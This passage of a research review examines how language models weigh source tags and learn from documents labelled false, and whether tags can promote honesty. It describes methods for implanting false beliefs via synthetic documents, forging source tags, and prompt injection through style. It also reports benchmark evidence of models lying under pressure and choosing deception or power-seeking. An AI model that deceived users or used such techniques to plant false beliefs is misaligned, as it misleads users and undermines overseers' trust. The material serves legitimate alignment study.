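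Most real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was correct. In the first stage, a share α of tag A's definitions fit the questions, while 1 − α of tag B's did. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information, and how much the model relied on a definition depended only on whether it fit the questions. As α rose, the tag had more effect on how much the model relied on a definition. At α = 0.95, the model relied more on tag A's wrong definitions than on tag B's correct ones, although the training questions showed which were wrong.

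The source's general record outweighed the evidence about the particular claim. If large models behave the same way, they may learn the rare errors of a mostly accurate website more readily than the corrections on an unreliable one. Someone who wanted to plant a false claim could also publish accurate ones under the same tag first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a model could treat a popular conspiracy theory as reliable because so much other text agrees with it.

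It is less certain that a tag with a good record has an advantage over a tag with no record. As mentioned in the first section, after two-stage training the model did better on direct questions about aliases with the unfamiliar tag C than about those with tag A. But when the researchers mixed the data from both stages and trained on everything at once, the model did better with tag A. The two-stage version is the cleaner test of whether earlier training changes later learning, though the mixed version is more like pretraining, where a model trains on a source's old and new claims together.

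The differences are small throughout, and only in the experiment with numbers did Krasheninnikov and colleagues train language models from scratch.

### Storing a claim and using it

During the second stage, the training loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, meaning that the model could predict the person's name from the alias about as well after tag B as after tag A. It had therefore memorized both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used one kind more readily than the other to answer questions.

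*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies this distinction between storing and using a fact in an experiment with a similar two-stage design but no source tags. In the first stage, one model learned the capitals of fictional countries from plain statements, while another saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogues. Both models then trained on identical statements about new countries. The table shows how often each model gave the right capital for these new countries.

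| Prompt | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |

The first model's answers to the first prompt show that it had learned the new facts, but it couldn't retrieve them when given the other two prompts. Replacing its internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful prompt raised the score on the second prompt from 0 to 96.3 percent. Even when Jang and colleagues paired every country in the first stage with another country's capital, the average score on the last two prompts was 68.1 percent, compared with 1.2 percent after accurate statements alone. So earlier training can greatly change how a model uses new facts without involving any judgment of truth.

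In the alias experiment, this kind of difference in prompts can't explain the gap between the tags, because all the definitions had the same form. But the gap may also reflect how the model retrieves definitions. According to the selective retrieval hypothesis, the model stores definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways. In the first stage, it learns to use tag A's definitions when it answers questions, because they help, and to ignore tag B's. New definitions are stored near old ones with the same tag, so the model uses or ignores them in the same way.

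Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by giving the model a question about an alias and using a probe to predict, from the model's activations, which tag had come with the definition. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance, so the model probably doesn't retrieve the tag when it answers. They conclude that the hypothesis is wrong or at least incomplete. It could still be that the model searches only where it stored tag A's definitions, which has nothing useful for the other aliases. The probe's failure counts against this version too, though less strongly, because the probe also couldn't tell whether an alias had a definition at all.

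Their other main hypothesis concerns the updates during training. The gradient of a text's loss shows how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Let θ be the parameters, η the size of the step, g_d the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. After one step of training on the definition, the loss on the question is approximately

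L_q(θ − η g_d) ≈ L_q(θ) − η (g_d · g_q)

A definition helps more with the question when the two gradients point in more similar directions, because their product is then larger. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients were already better aligned for definitions with tag A than for those with tag B, so the first stage had prepared the model to learn more from tag A.

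This is good evidence about when the change happens, but it only partly explains it. By the formula, better alignment means almost the same thing as a definition helping more with its questions, so the cause of the alignment still needs explaining. One possible cause is that each update uses a small random batch of text. Earlier theoretical work suggests that this favors parameters for which the gradients of different batches agree, and that the tendency weakens as batches grow. As expected, the difference between the tags shrank with larger batches and nearly disappeared when a batch contained almost the whole dataset. But with larger batches the models also got worse at every question, so the cause isn't clear. The answer would matter for pretraining, because developers often train large models on batches of millions of tokens, while the main runs here used 256 short texts at a time.

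A third possibility is that the model learns to read tag A as "is" and tag B as "is not". That describes the behavior well, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone could have used it to predict the result. When they skipped the first stage and used the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags, the model learned the "is" statements better when tested with direct questions, but not when asked about things like the country where the person lived.

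### TechNews against BusinessNews

A larger effect appears when two sources contradict each other. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 made-up chatbots, each with one description from "TechNews" and a different one from "BusinessNews". For example, TechNews might say that a chatbot answers in German, and BusinessNews that it gives the opposite of any adjective. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two. They then tested which description the model would give for the other 20.

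| Share of untagged descriptions that agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version for the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned which source to follow even when that source was wrong a quarter of the time. The name TechNews may have helped a little, since it suggests a source that knows about chatbots, and the model somewhat favored TechNews when neither source was more reliable. Berglund and colleagues didn't report a version with BusinessNews as the more reliable source. But the name was the same in every row, so it can't explain the rise from 60 percent to more than 90.

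These percentages are much higher than the small differences in the alias experiment would suggest, perhaps partly because the model was larger. The task was also easier in one respect, because the model had stored two descriptions and only had to choose between them. Even a slight preference can decide such a choice every time. The second stage of the alias experiment gave each alias only one definition and measured how much the model learned from it.

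The experiment shows that a source's record can determine which claim a model repeats, but leaves open whether it also affects what the model does. This limit matters for the idea of internalizing a claim, because the model had to state what a chatbot does but didn't have to act on the description. Models did much worse at acting on descriptions in the same paper. After fine-tuning on repeated copies of a description such as "Pangolin answers in German", GPT-3 almost never behaved like the chatbot when a prompt used the chatbot's name. When the researchers rephrased each description in 300 ways, it succeeded 17 percent of the time. Early attempts to combine the acting task with reliable and unreliable sources were inconclusive.

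*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes abduction as an explanation for both experiments. Abduction is reasoning from observations to the hypothesis that would best explain them. Here the hypothesis is that a certain source is reliable, and the observations are texts that agree with what the source said. No single document contains both the source's claims and their consequences, so the model has to connect them across its training data. This account identifies what the model has to infer in both experiments, but explains little about how ordinary training leads it to that inference.

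### Documents that look credible

Krasheninnikov and colleagues list a test on realistic data as important future work. The closest test to this is in *Believe It or Not*, which took up their idea while studying how to make models believe false facts. The researchers fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of artificial documents that present a falsehood as common knowledge, such as the claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F. They wanted the belief to affect more than the models' answers to direct questions. In one test, according to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, the model has to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long an oven lasts at that temperature. The main comparison used Llama 70B Instruct, which has 25 times as many parameters as the model in the alias experiment.

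To find out whether credibility matters, the researchers had Claude revise the documents in four ways and trained a model on each set:

| Change to the documents | Effect on the model's belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | No difference |
| Believable fictional people and institutions | No difference |
| No people, institutions or other signs of credibility | No difference |
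| Everyday words in place of technical language | Somewhat lower on some tests |

The only change that had an effect was therefore one of style, and even that result is uncertain. Removing the technical terms often made the documents more generic in other ways. The drop was also clearest on a test that uses highly technical descriptions of the false fact, and documents in everyday language would prepare the model less well for those. The documents' credibility mattered less than whether they agreed with one another and stated the false fact directly, both of which strengthened the false belief.

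This is compatible with the experiments with tags, where only one of the two sources consistently agreed with other training text. Here all the fine-tuning documents supported the same falsehood, so they gave the model no basis for telling good sources from bad ones, and the names could have an effect only through what the model had learned about them in pretraining. The names were also scattered through the text instead of placed at the front. The number of documents may also have hidden a small effect, because 10,000 were already enough to produce strong belief in the more plausible falsehoods, and the main runs used 40,000.

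Even so, the result is evidence against a strong version of the idea. Pretraining data includes a lot of text by and about reputable institutions. If training on it had taught the model to learn much more from any document that cites them, removing their names should have weakened the false belief. Either pretraining without tags teaches only a weak tendency to learn more from text linked to reputable institutions, or that tendency depends on where a document comes from, not whom it mentions.

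## Does labelling text as false or fictional stop a model from believing it?

Usually it doesn't, at least in fine-tuning. A model trained on thousands of documents asserting a false claim tends to treat the claim as true, even if every document opens with a warning. Warnings help mainly when the claim contradicts something the model has already learned well. Training that also shows the model how to answer questions about the claim works much better.

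### How researchers test belief

After fine-tuning, a model might repeat a claim only because it has seen the words so often. *Believe It or Not* therefore also measures whether the model uses the claim in other tasks and defends it when challenged. The researchers tested 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news (a golfer turned down a new league) to "egregious" errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Here are some of the tests, applied to the claim about baking cakes at 450°F:

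| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Direct question | Answer an open question about baking temperatures |
| Practical task | Write software for a smart oven |
| Consequence | Describe the temperature safety rules of a commercial bakery |
| Warning | Answer after a message that its recent training included something false |
| Debate | Defend its answer for four turns against a model that points out contradictions |

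The challenges help distinguish belief from playing along. When the researchers only put a false claim in the prompt, with persuasive supporting details, the model used it in practical tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. After training on documents, the model maintained most claims and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Belief in the egregious claims was less robust. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

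Asking the model directly is the weakest of these tests. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that models often state an implanted fact correctly when asked, but then ignore it in tasks where it matters.

Researchers also use probes to look inside the model. In *Believe It or Not*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained on other implanted claims, could still distinguish most implanted claims from real facts, though not the most plausible ones.

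### Warnings on the documents

The researchers then put a warning at the top of every training document. A short version said the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the claim and identified its untrue parts. Both versions reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. A more conspicuous label, calling the document a fake from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

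When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognized that the documents were false. Even without a warning, it rated the documents on many subjects as highly artificial before training on them, but still came to believe them. A model that can judge a document when asked evidently doesn't necessarily apply that judgment while it trains.

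An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt (instructions that apply throughout the conversation) that listed the false claims, said they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When tested without this prompt, the model showed no belief in any category of claim. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents fully prevented belief only in the egregious claims.

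*Believe It or Not* suggests that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contained the false account, so a model that follows instructions well could predict the answers without storing much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even a meaningless tag can affect how readily a model mentions a claim. In the main experiments of *Believe It or Not*, every document began with the same neutral marker, which the model wasn't trained to predict. The marker made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still believed it when tested without the marker. Højmark and Scheurer left the marker out because they wanted their models to bring up the implanted facts more often.

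### A module that edits the gradient

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested longer labels on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Several sentences before and after each document stated that its events never happened and its details were invented. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, and another described a made-up dentist in Portland. The rest covered 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. The table shows how often the models' answers treated the claims as false.

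| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with labels | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No labels, with a "fiction" module | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| No labels, with a "planted test" module | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| No labels, plus example answers | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

The labels made no consistent difference. With the labels, the models called the claims fictional about 9 percent of the time on average. Penman reports about 91 percent for the module overall, but the four scores for the "fiction" version average 88 percent.

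Penman counted an answer as accepting a claim if it asserted the claim or just added details that fit, such as opening hours for the dentist's practice. The 9 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that the models asserted the claims in all their other answers. People talk this way about fictional characters without believing in them. But such an answer would mislead a user who had never heard of the dentist, so the strict rule is reasonable for measuring whether a model warns its users.

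The module, which Penman calls Goggles, changes what the model learns from a document without changing the document. Fine-tuning here leaves the model's original parameters W₀ fixed and trains a small adapter, made of two thin matrices A and B, at many points in the network. For an input x, the output at each of these points is

W₀x + BAx

Ordinary training updates A and B using the gradient g of the document's loss. At each point, a small network takes the input, the gradient arriving at the adapter and the adapter's current output, and calculates a correction r. The training algorithm then uses g + r instead of g. Penman removes the module when training ends, leaving an ordinary adapter.

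To find useful corrections, Penman first produced example answers. The original model answered questions about thousands of subjects with a prompt that gave it the false claim and told it that the claim was fictional. Penman then trained new adapters through the module, using documents on the same subjects with no such prompt, and adjusted the module to reduce

L = KL(claim questions) + KL(unrelated questions)

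KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term compares the newly trained model with the one that treated the claim as fictional. The second keeps answers to unrelated questions close to the original model's. After training the module for about 190 GPU hours, Penman froze it and used it on new documents. Scores on TruthfulQA and a difficult science exam stayed within measurement error of the original model's.

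Penman also tested whether the effect lasts. For the Sheeran and dentist claims, the model trained for 656 steps on about 10,000 documents asserting the claim, mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. It soon began to call the claim false and still did at the end of the run. This required practice on long runs. A module that had practiced only on 20-step runs ended at 32 percent for Sheeran.

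Penman describes this as persistence under training that pushes the model back toward the claim. But the module was switched on for every document that asserted the claim, and only the unrelated text bypassed it. The result therefore shows that the correction keeps working over a long training run, but not whether the model would still call the claim false after further training on the same documents with the module off.

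The model trained on the "planted test" version learned that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had planted the documents as a test. It mentioned this origin in 79 percent of the answers that rejected the dentist claim, and never in answers to neutral questions. A model can therefore learn where a claim came from without a provenance tag in the text.

However, the module cannot detect falsehoods. A developer chooses which documents to pass through it, and it would presumably frame an accurate document as fiction too. Penman has tested it only with adapters on one 8-billion-parameter model, and each new model or framing needs its own module.

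### Why a label may fail

A model can still lower its training loss by learning a claim that is labelled false. Suppose that, before training, it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to "Ed Sheeran" as the next words after "The men's 100 meters gold went to". If learning the claim raises this probability to nearly 1, the loss falls by about 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) each time a document repeats the sentence. A label marking the document as false may lead the model to expect an unlikely winner, but it doesn't identify the winner, so learning the claim still provides most of that reduction.

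A person would remember the claim as something written in the labeled documents. The model could do the same, but its training doesn't favor this. If every document about Sheeran's victory carries the label, a model that asserts the victory only after the label has the same loss as one that asserts it everywhere. The two differ only on unlabeled questions, such as "Who won the 100 meters in 2024?", which the training data don't contain.

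The last row of Penman's table supports this explanation. In that test, Penman trained the model on the unlabeled documents together with example answers that treated the claims as fictional. The model then called the claims false 95 to 100 percent of the time, so it could learn to reject claims while training on documents that assert them. When the documents were labeled instead, no example answers linked the labels to the way the model should answer questions about the content. The training questions provided such a link for the random tags in the alias experiment, and the software that generates the text provided one for harmfulness tags.

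Penman suggests another possible cause, that a label has little effect because it is much shorter than the document. In *Believe It or Not*, the longer warning worked no better than the short one on plausible claims, so this is less likely to be the main cause.

A tag can sometimes limit a belief to prompts that contain the tag. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted to build a model that believes whatever is written in a special tag in its prompt. For example, if the tag contained the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, the model should give a high altitude for Canada's capital without mentioning the tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 facts, and each document came after a tag containing its fact. Most of the documents were about false facts.

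The researchers chose the learning rate by checking whether the model's belief in false facts depended on the tag. At the lowest of three rates, the model was no more likely than before to believe a false fact when the tag was absent. At two and four times that rate, it began to believe the false facts without the tag as well.

Several differences could explain why this tag kept the claims from affecting untagged answers when warnings did not. The tag stated the claim, so the model could read it there instead of storing it. The longer warning in *Believe It or Not* also summarized the claim, but the claim was the same in every document, so the model could just as easily memorize it. Reading the tag is more useful when there are a thousand different facts. Sutradhar and Roger also included ordinary untagged questions answered by the original model, which gave their model practice answering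 normally when no fact was supplied. They didn't test these differences separately.

The wording of a label may matter too. In informal experiments described on an online forum, simply stating that a document was false had little effect. Labels of similar length that named a well-known fiction author as the source, or quoted a credible expert denying the claim, reduced belief noticeably more. The experimenter guessed that these labels look more like pretraining text, where stories have authors and experts dispute claims. But the experiments covered only one claim, about sport, and the experimenter later attributed much of the difference to phrasing. Labels that mentioned athletics or medals worked better, perhaps because they identified what was false.

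### How far fine-tuning resembles pretraining

These experiments train a finished model on thousands of repetitions of one claim, which is not how models usually encounter fiction. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn that training on a narrow subject leaves most of a model's other behavior unconstrained and can make the subject unusually prominent. In early tests, models brought up implanted facts in largely unrelated conversations. Mixing in general text reduced this problem, and both *Believe It or Not* and Penman's long runs did this. Even so, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, caution that narrowly fine-tuned models may not realistically represent models with broader training.

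Narrow fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones, which a fiction label depends on. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether names were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and places they had made up. The original model distinguished them well. Fine-tuning on documents about a single false fact weakened this ability, while their own training on many facts with tags preserved most of it. A model that has partly lost this ability may accept labeled fiction more readily than it would have in pretraining.

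Pretraining also differs from the labeled documents in that knowing a text is fictional helps the model predict how other documents treat its contents. Besides the Harry Potter novels, a model reads reviews that discuss Hogwarts as an invention, encyclopedia entries that call it fictional and interviews with the author. Similarly, a correction of a rumor usually states what really happened, and other pages often agree with the correction. These benefits are smaller for an obscure story that nobody discusses, but such a story is also unlikely to appear in thousands of documents, and *Believe It or Not* typically needed thousands to make a model believe something.

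None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on labeled fiction, so we don't know how well labels would work in pretraining. The fine-tuning results apply more directly to later stages of development. Cloud and Slocum note that post-training is probably much narrower than pretraining, and Penman reports that developers increasingly use artificial documents to shape what models know and value. If a developer adds labeled falsehoods in these later stages, the model will probably believe many of them unless the training also includes examples of the right answers.

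## Can source and quality tags make a model more honest?

At best, a tag for reliable sources makes a model write what those sources would write. Honesty requires a model to say what it believes and admit what it doesn't know, and neither a web address nor a quality grade indicates what the model knows. Experiments on these tags have mostly measured benchmark scores, tone and safety, so the evidence about honesty comes from theory and from other kinds of training. That evidence suggests that ordinary source and quality tags would do little for honesty, and that tags marking deceit or the model's own ignorance are more likely to help.

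### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks what year the computer scientist Adam Kalai completed his doctoral dissertation. The right answer is 2001. In the table, a model's belief means the answer it gives consistently when the prompt doesn't favor another.

| Answer | What the model believes | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2001 | Yes | Yes |
| 2002 | 2002, which it learned from a page with a mistake | No | Yes |
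| 2007, with a university and a title | Nothing, since it gives a different year each time | No | No |

Language models sometimes give specific but false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. They gave three different titles and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007, all wrong. Another model, asked for Kalai's birthday only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

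A model can also lie, for example by answering 2007 when it believes 2001. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models for this by giving each a task that created pressure to state something false, then asking neutral questions to establish what it believed. No model was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models are from early 2025 or before, but the result shows that higher accuracy is not evidence of greater honesty.

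Ren and colleagues don't count an invented answer as a lie, because a model without a consistent belief has no belief for the answer to contradict. Inventing an answer is still a failure of honesty in the broader sense, which includes admitting ignorance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that researchers have no working definition of honesty when they can't tell what a model takes to be true.

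### What a reliable source would print

Reference works seldom contain the words "I don't know". When an encyclopedia's editors can't find out when a village was founded, they usually leave the date out, so "The village was founded in" is almost always followed by a year. A model that hasn't learned the year will tend to state one anyway, in the encyclopedia's confident tone.

Sources that do admit ignorance don't solve the problem, because the admissions reflect what the writers knew. Someone on a forum may not know the capital of Australia, but the model does. For a question q and a tag c, a model that predicts its training text perfectly would give

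p("I don't know" | q, c) = the share of replies to q under tag c that admit ignorance

No term on the right-hand side depends on whether the model knows the answer. The model would admit ignorance too rarely under an encyclopedia's tag, and under a forum's tag it might say it doesn't know answers that it does know.

Naming a respected source in the prompt can even remove a model's admission that a problem has no single solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes giving a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment here means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model wrote that there was, unfortunately, no single solution. When the title began with "ARC Technical Report", which names a research organization, the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and described what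 it would cover. These are single samples, but the model is very unlikely to have learned a solution from the extra words.

### Why a perfect source would not be enough

Even if every document under a tag were true, a model that imitated them would still make things up. Kalai and colleagues prove this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Their theorem assumes training text without errors, which is the best that a reliable-source tag could select.

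Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N the number of examples, and E the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the model's error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples, a fifth of them about people whose birthday appears once, the minimum is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18 percent if δ is negligible.

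The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If many facts appear exactly once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. The share of facts that appear once estimates how often a new question will concern a missing fact, in which case the model can only guess.

Kalai and colleagues note that a program could avoid inventing answers by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to all others. But such a program would no longer imitate its training text, and δ would be large. A source tag changes which text the model imitates, but the model is still trained to imitate. The tag could still help with another kind of error, in which the model knows the truth but repeats a popular misconception because many writers do.

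### The case for tagging deceit

Roger Dearnaley's 2023 forum post, *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, is more hopeful. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The post extends the good/bad symbols of Korbak and colleagues to more abstract behavior, such as deceit. A classifier would tag every sentence in the training data in which someone deceives or recommends deceiving, and the model would train on the tagged text throughout pretraining. When people use the model, software would set the probability of the deceit tag to zero, so that the model could not start a passage of the kind it had learned to tag.

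This has an advantage over a prompt that describes an honest assistant. Liars also present themselves as honest, so such a description could plausibly open a story about a liar. In the tagged training data, a liar's deceptions carry the tag even when the liar claims to be honest.

Dearnaley also argues that the labeling is feasible, because the classifier would have to catch deceit by people who wrote before it existed and had no reason to evade it, not by a superintelligent AI. Running GPT-4 over a training set once would have cost less than training a model like GPT-4 on it, and a cheaper classifier could learn from GPT-4's labels. The software could also record the tag's probability before setting it to zero, and so detect when a user's prompt was pushing the model toward deceit. Further tags could mark fiction, where invention is welcome, and high-stakes subjects such as medical advice,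 where it is dangerous.

If honest writers form a cluster, as the truthful agents did in Joshi and colleagues' experiment, blocking the deceit tag might select an honest persona on all subjects, including those where the classifier missed most of the lies.

A deceit tag is closer to honesty than a reliability tag, because deceit means saying something one doesn't believe. But the classifier has only the text to work from, so it can recognize a lie when a novel reveals the character's thoughts or a court describes a fraud, yet may mistake a skillful false advertisement for a sincere one. Facts that a model confidently invents are even harder to detect. Honest biographers who give a birthday usually know it, so the training data contain few guessed dates that look sincere. A model that imitates these biographers will give a date even when it hasn't learned the right one, and its training gives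 it no reason to predict the deceit tag.

Dearnaley lists other weaknesses. Developers have to name the kinds of bad behavior in advance, skilled attackers can fool classifiers, a yes-or-no tag imposes a sharp cutoff on behavior that comes in degrees, and every change to the tags requires pretraining again. The method might also fail with an AI capable enough to invent new kinds of misconduct. In the post, Dearnaley argues for the idea but doesn't test it.

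*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to testing whether pretraining can install a truthful persona. The researchers inserted short first-person comments into about 10 percent of the training documents. Each comment followed a special symbol for the assistant and judged the preceding text by a written set of values. The researchers gave the trained models moral dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. Models with 3 billion parameters that were trained with the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. Models that were trained with the comments only at the end of pretraining, or not at all, ranked learning and creativity highest.

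The symbol itself seems to have mattered little. The models made fewer harmful choices in the dilemmas only if their post-training used answers in the same voice as the comments, and using the same symbol in post-training had only a small effect. Replacing the symbol at test time hardly changed the models' values. The persona apparently came from what the comments said and how they said it. The dilemmas measure which option a model chooses, which may not predict whether it will answer "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned.

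### Trustworthy or only trusted

Hubinger and colleagues describe a limit that applies to any tag. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a security camera will show. Its users can ask for a prediction given that the camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not given that the diamond is really there, because a thief could put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, a tag indicates to the model that a text with this tag appeared in the data, not whether the text is true.

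They still think tags with web addresses and dates would help. A model asked for a definitive textbook on a hard problem might produce an April Fools' joke, and including the address of a serious site in the prompt makes that less likely. But someone can fake an address or attach the wrong one, so they advise developers to keep the tags in the training data as genuine as possible, and to make this obvious to the model.

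A quality tag gives the model a labeler's verdict. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar problem in training with rewards. A model rewarded for helpfulness might learn to predict a helpful AI, or an AI that pretends to be helpful. A model rewarded for beautiful pictures might learn what is beautiful, what the rater finds beautiful, or how to flatter the rater.

A tag that means "trustworthy" has the same ambiguity. One model might link the tag to true claims and another to claims that the labeler thinks are true. Both fit the data equally well wherever the labeler is right. They differ only on the labeler's mistakes, and there the second model fits better. Suppose that 2 percent of the tags are wrong because the labeler shares some popular misconceptions. A model that knows which claims are true, but nothing about the labeler, can do no better in predicting the tags than an average loss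 of

−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 = 0.098 nats

A model that learns labelers' misconceptions as well as the facts could match every label. Training therefore favors this model, which outputs what labelers already believe, over one that learns only the facts. If the labelers' mistakes were random, neither model could predict them, and the first would have no advantage.

Labelers' tastes cause a similar problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. Quality tags based on such ratings would teach a model that good text rarely expresses doubt.

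### What later training leaves

Post-training can undo part of what pretraining achieves. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) summarizes evidence that models are still poor at declining questions they can't answer, and that fine-tuning can make them worse at it.

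Two studies of documents about AI give some idea of how durable a signal from pretraining is, though neither tests tags. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1 percent of one model's training text consisted of artificial stories, articles and papers in which an AI was tempted to misbehave, for example by deceiving its developers, but behaved well. They then tested the models on thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option, covering topics including deception, flattery and the pursuit of power.

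| Model | Bad choices, scenarios that the documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received the same post-training on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 percent of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked nearly as well as using them throughout. But the post-training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning now used to train leading models.

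OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, included that step. Between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI. A second copy got the documents about badly behaved AI, and a third got neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training.

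On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The effect weakened in tests that looked less like the documents, one of which used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to produce deceptive replies. On most of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AI and the copy trained on documents about bad AI scored about the same, and neither did worse than the third copy. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

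In these less familiar tests, additional reinforcement learning affected scores more than the documents did, and usually improved them. Scores rose on every chat test except one about blackmail as this training continued. The study therefore shows that later training can outweigh the documents, but it doesn't show that later training makes models less honest. The study also used far fewer documents than Tice and colleagues' main experiment and introduced them late, so documents used from the start might have a more lasting effect.

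Another problem is that post-training conversations normally don't contain tags, so a model could lose its response to them, or keep it but never use it. The models of Gao and colleagues still reacted to web addresses after a cooldown on untagged text, so a short stretch of untagged pretraining may weaken this kind of control but doesn't erase it. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* leaves open whether its persona would survive it. In that study, further training on chemistry texts made all the models follow their values less well, and mixing in 5 percent of the earlier safety examples largely reversed the decline. A developer who relies on tags might similarly keep some tagged examples in every later stage.

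### Tags as switches

A model that has learned what a deceit tag means has also learned to deceive on request. As with toxic text, a company can block the tag in its own service, but anyone who has the model's parameters can supply it. The danger is greater for deceit because readers are less likely to notice a lie than an insult. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to make models behave worse, though in their experiment the bad documents had a much smaller effect than the good ones.

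Source tags are easy to forge. A user can type a reputable site's address above a false story, and a web page can include a line in the same format as the training tags. Developers can prevent the simplest forgeries by using special symbols that ordinary text cannot produce, but these won't help much if the model relies more on style than on tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who wrote a text more by how it sounds than by its tag. A model might therefore trust a false story written in the tone of an encyclopedia as much as it would a real encyclopedia entry, even without a forged address.

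Tags are harder to forge in the training data because the crawler records each page's real address. But someone could buy the expired domain of a respected newspaper, and the new pages would then carry the newspaper's tag.

Most people will use the model without a tag, and an untagged answer may mix what honest and dishonest writers would say. The operator can avoid this by adding a tag to every prompt or by choosing honest, untagged text for the cooldown.

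### Design choices for honesty

The scoring should change first. Accuracy needs its own tag, because a single grade lets polished writing make up for mistakes. The scorer should check claims against other documents, or run the code, instead of judging only how the text reads. Hubinger and colleagues suggest basing rewards on a person's estimate of the probability that a text has one definite property, which makes it clearer what the model is learning to produce. Tags should likewise rate whether a claim is correct rather than whether the text is good.

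Style should vary within each label. In the invented example below, a scorer has labeled 1,000 documents for accuracy.

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 400 | 100 |
| Inaccurate | 100 | 400 |

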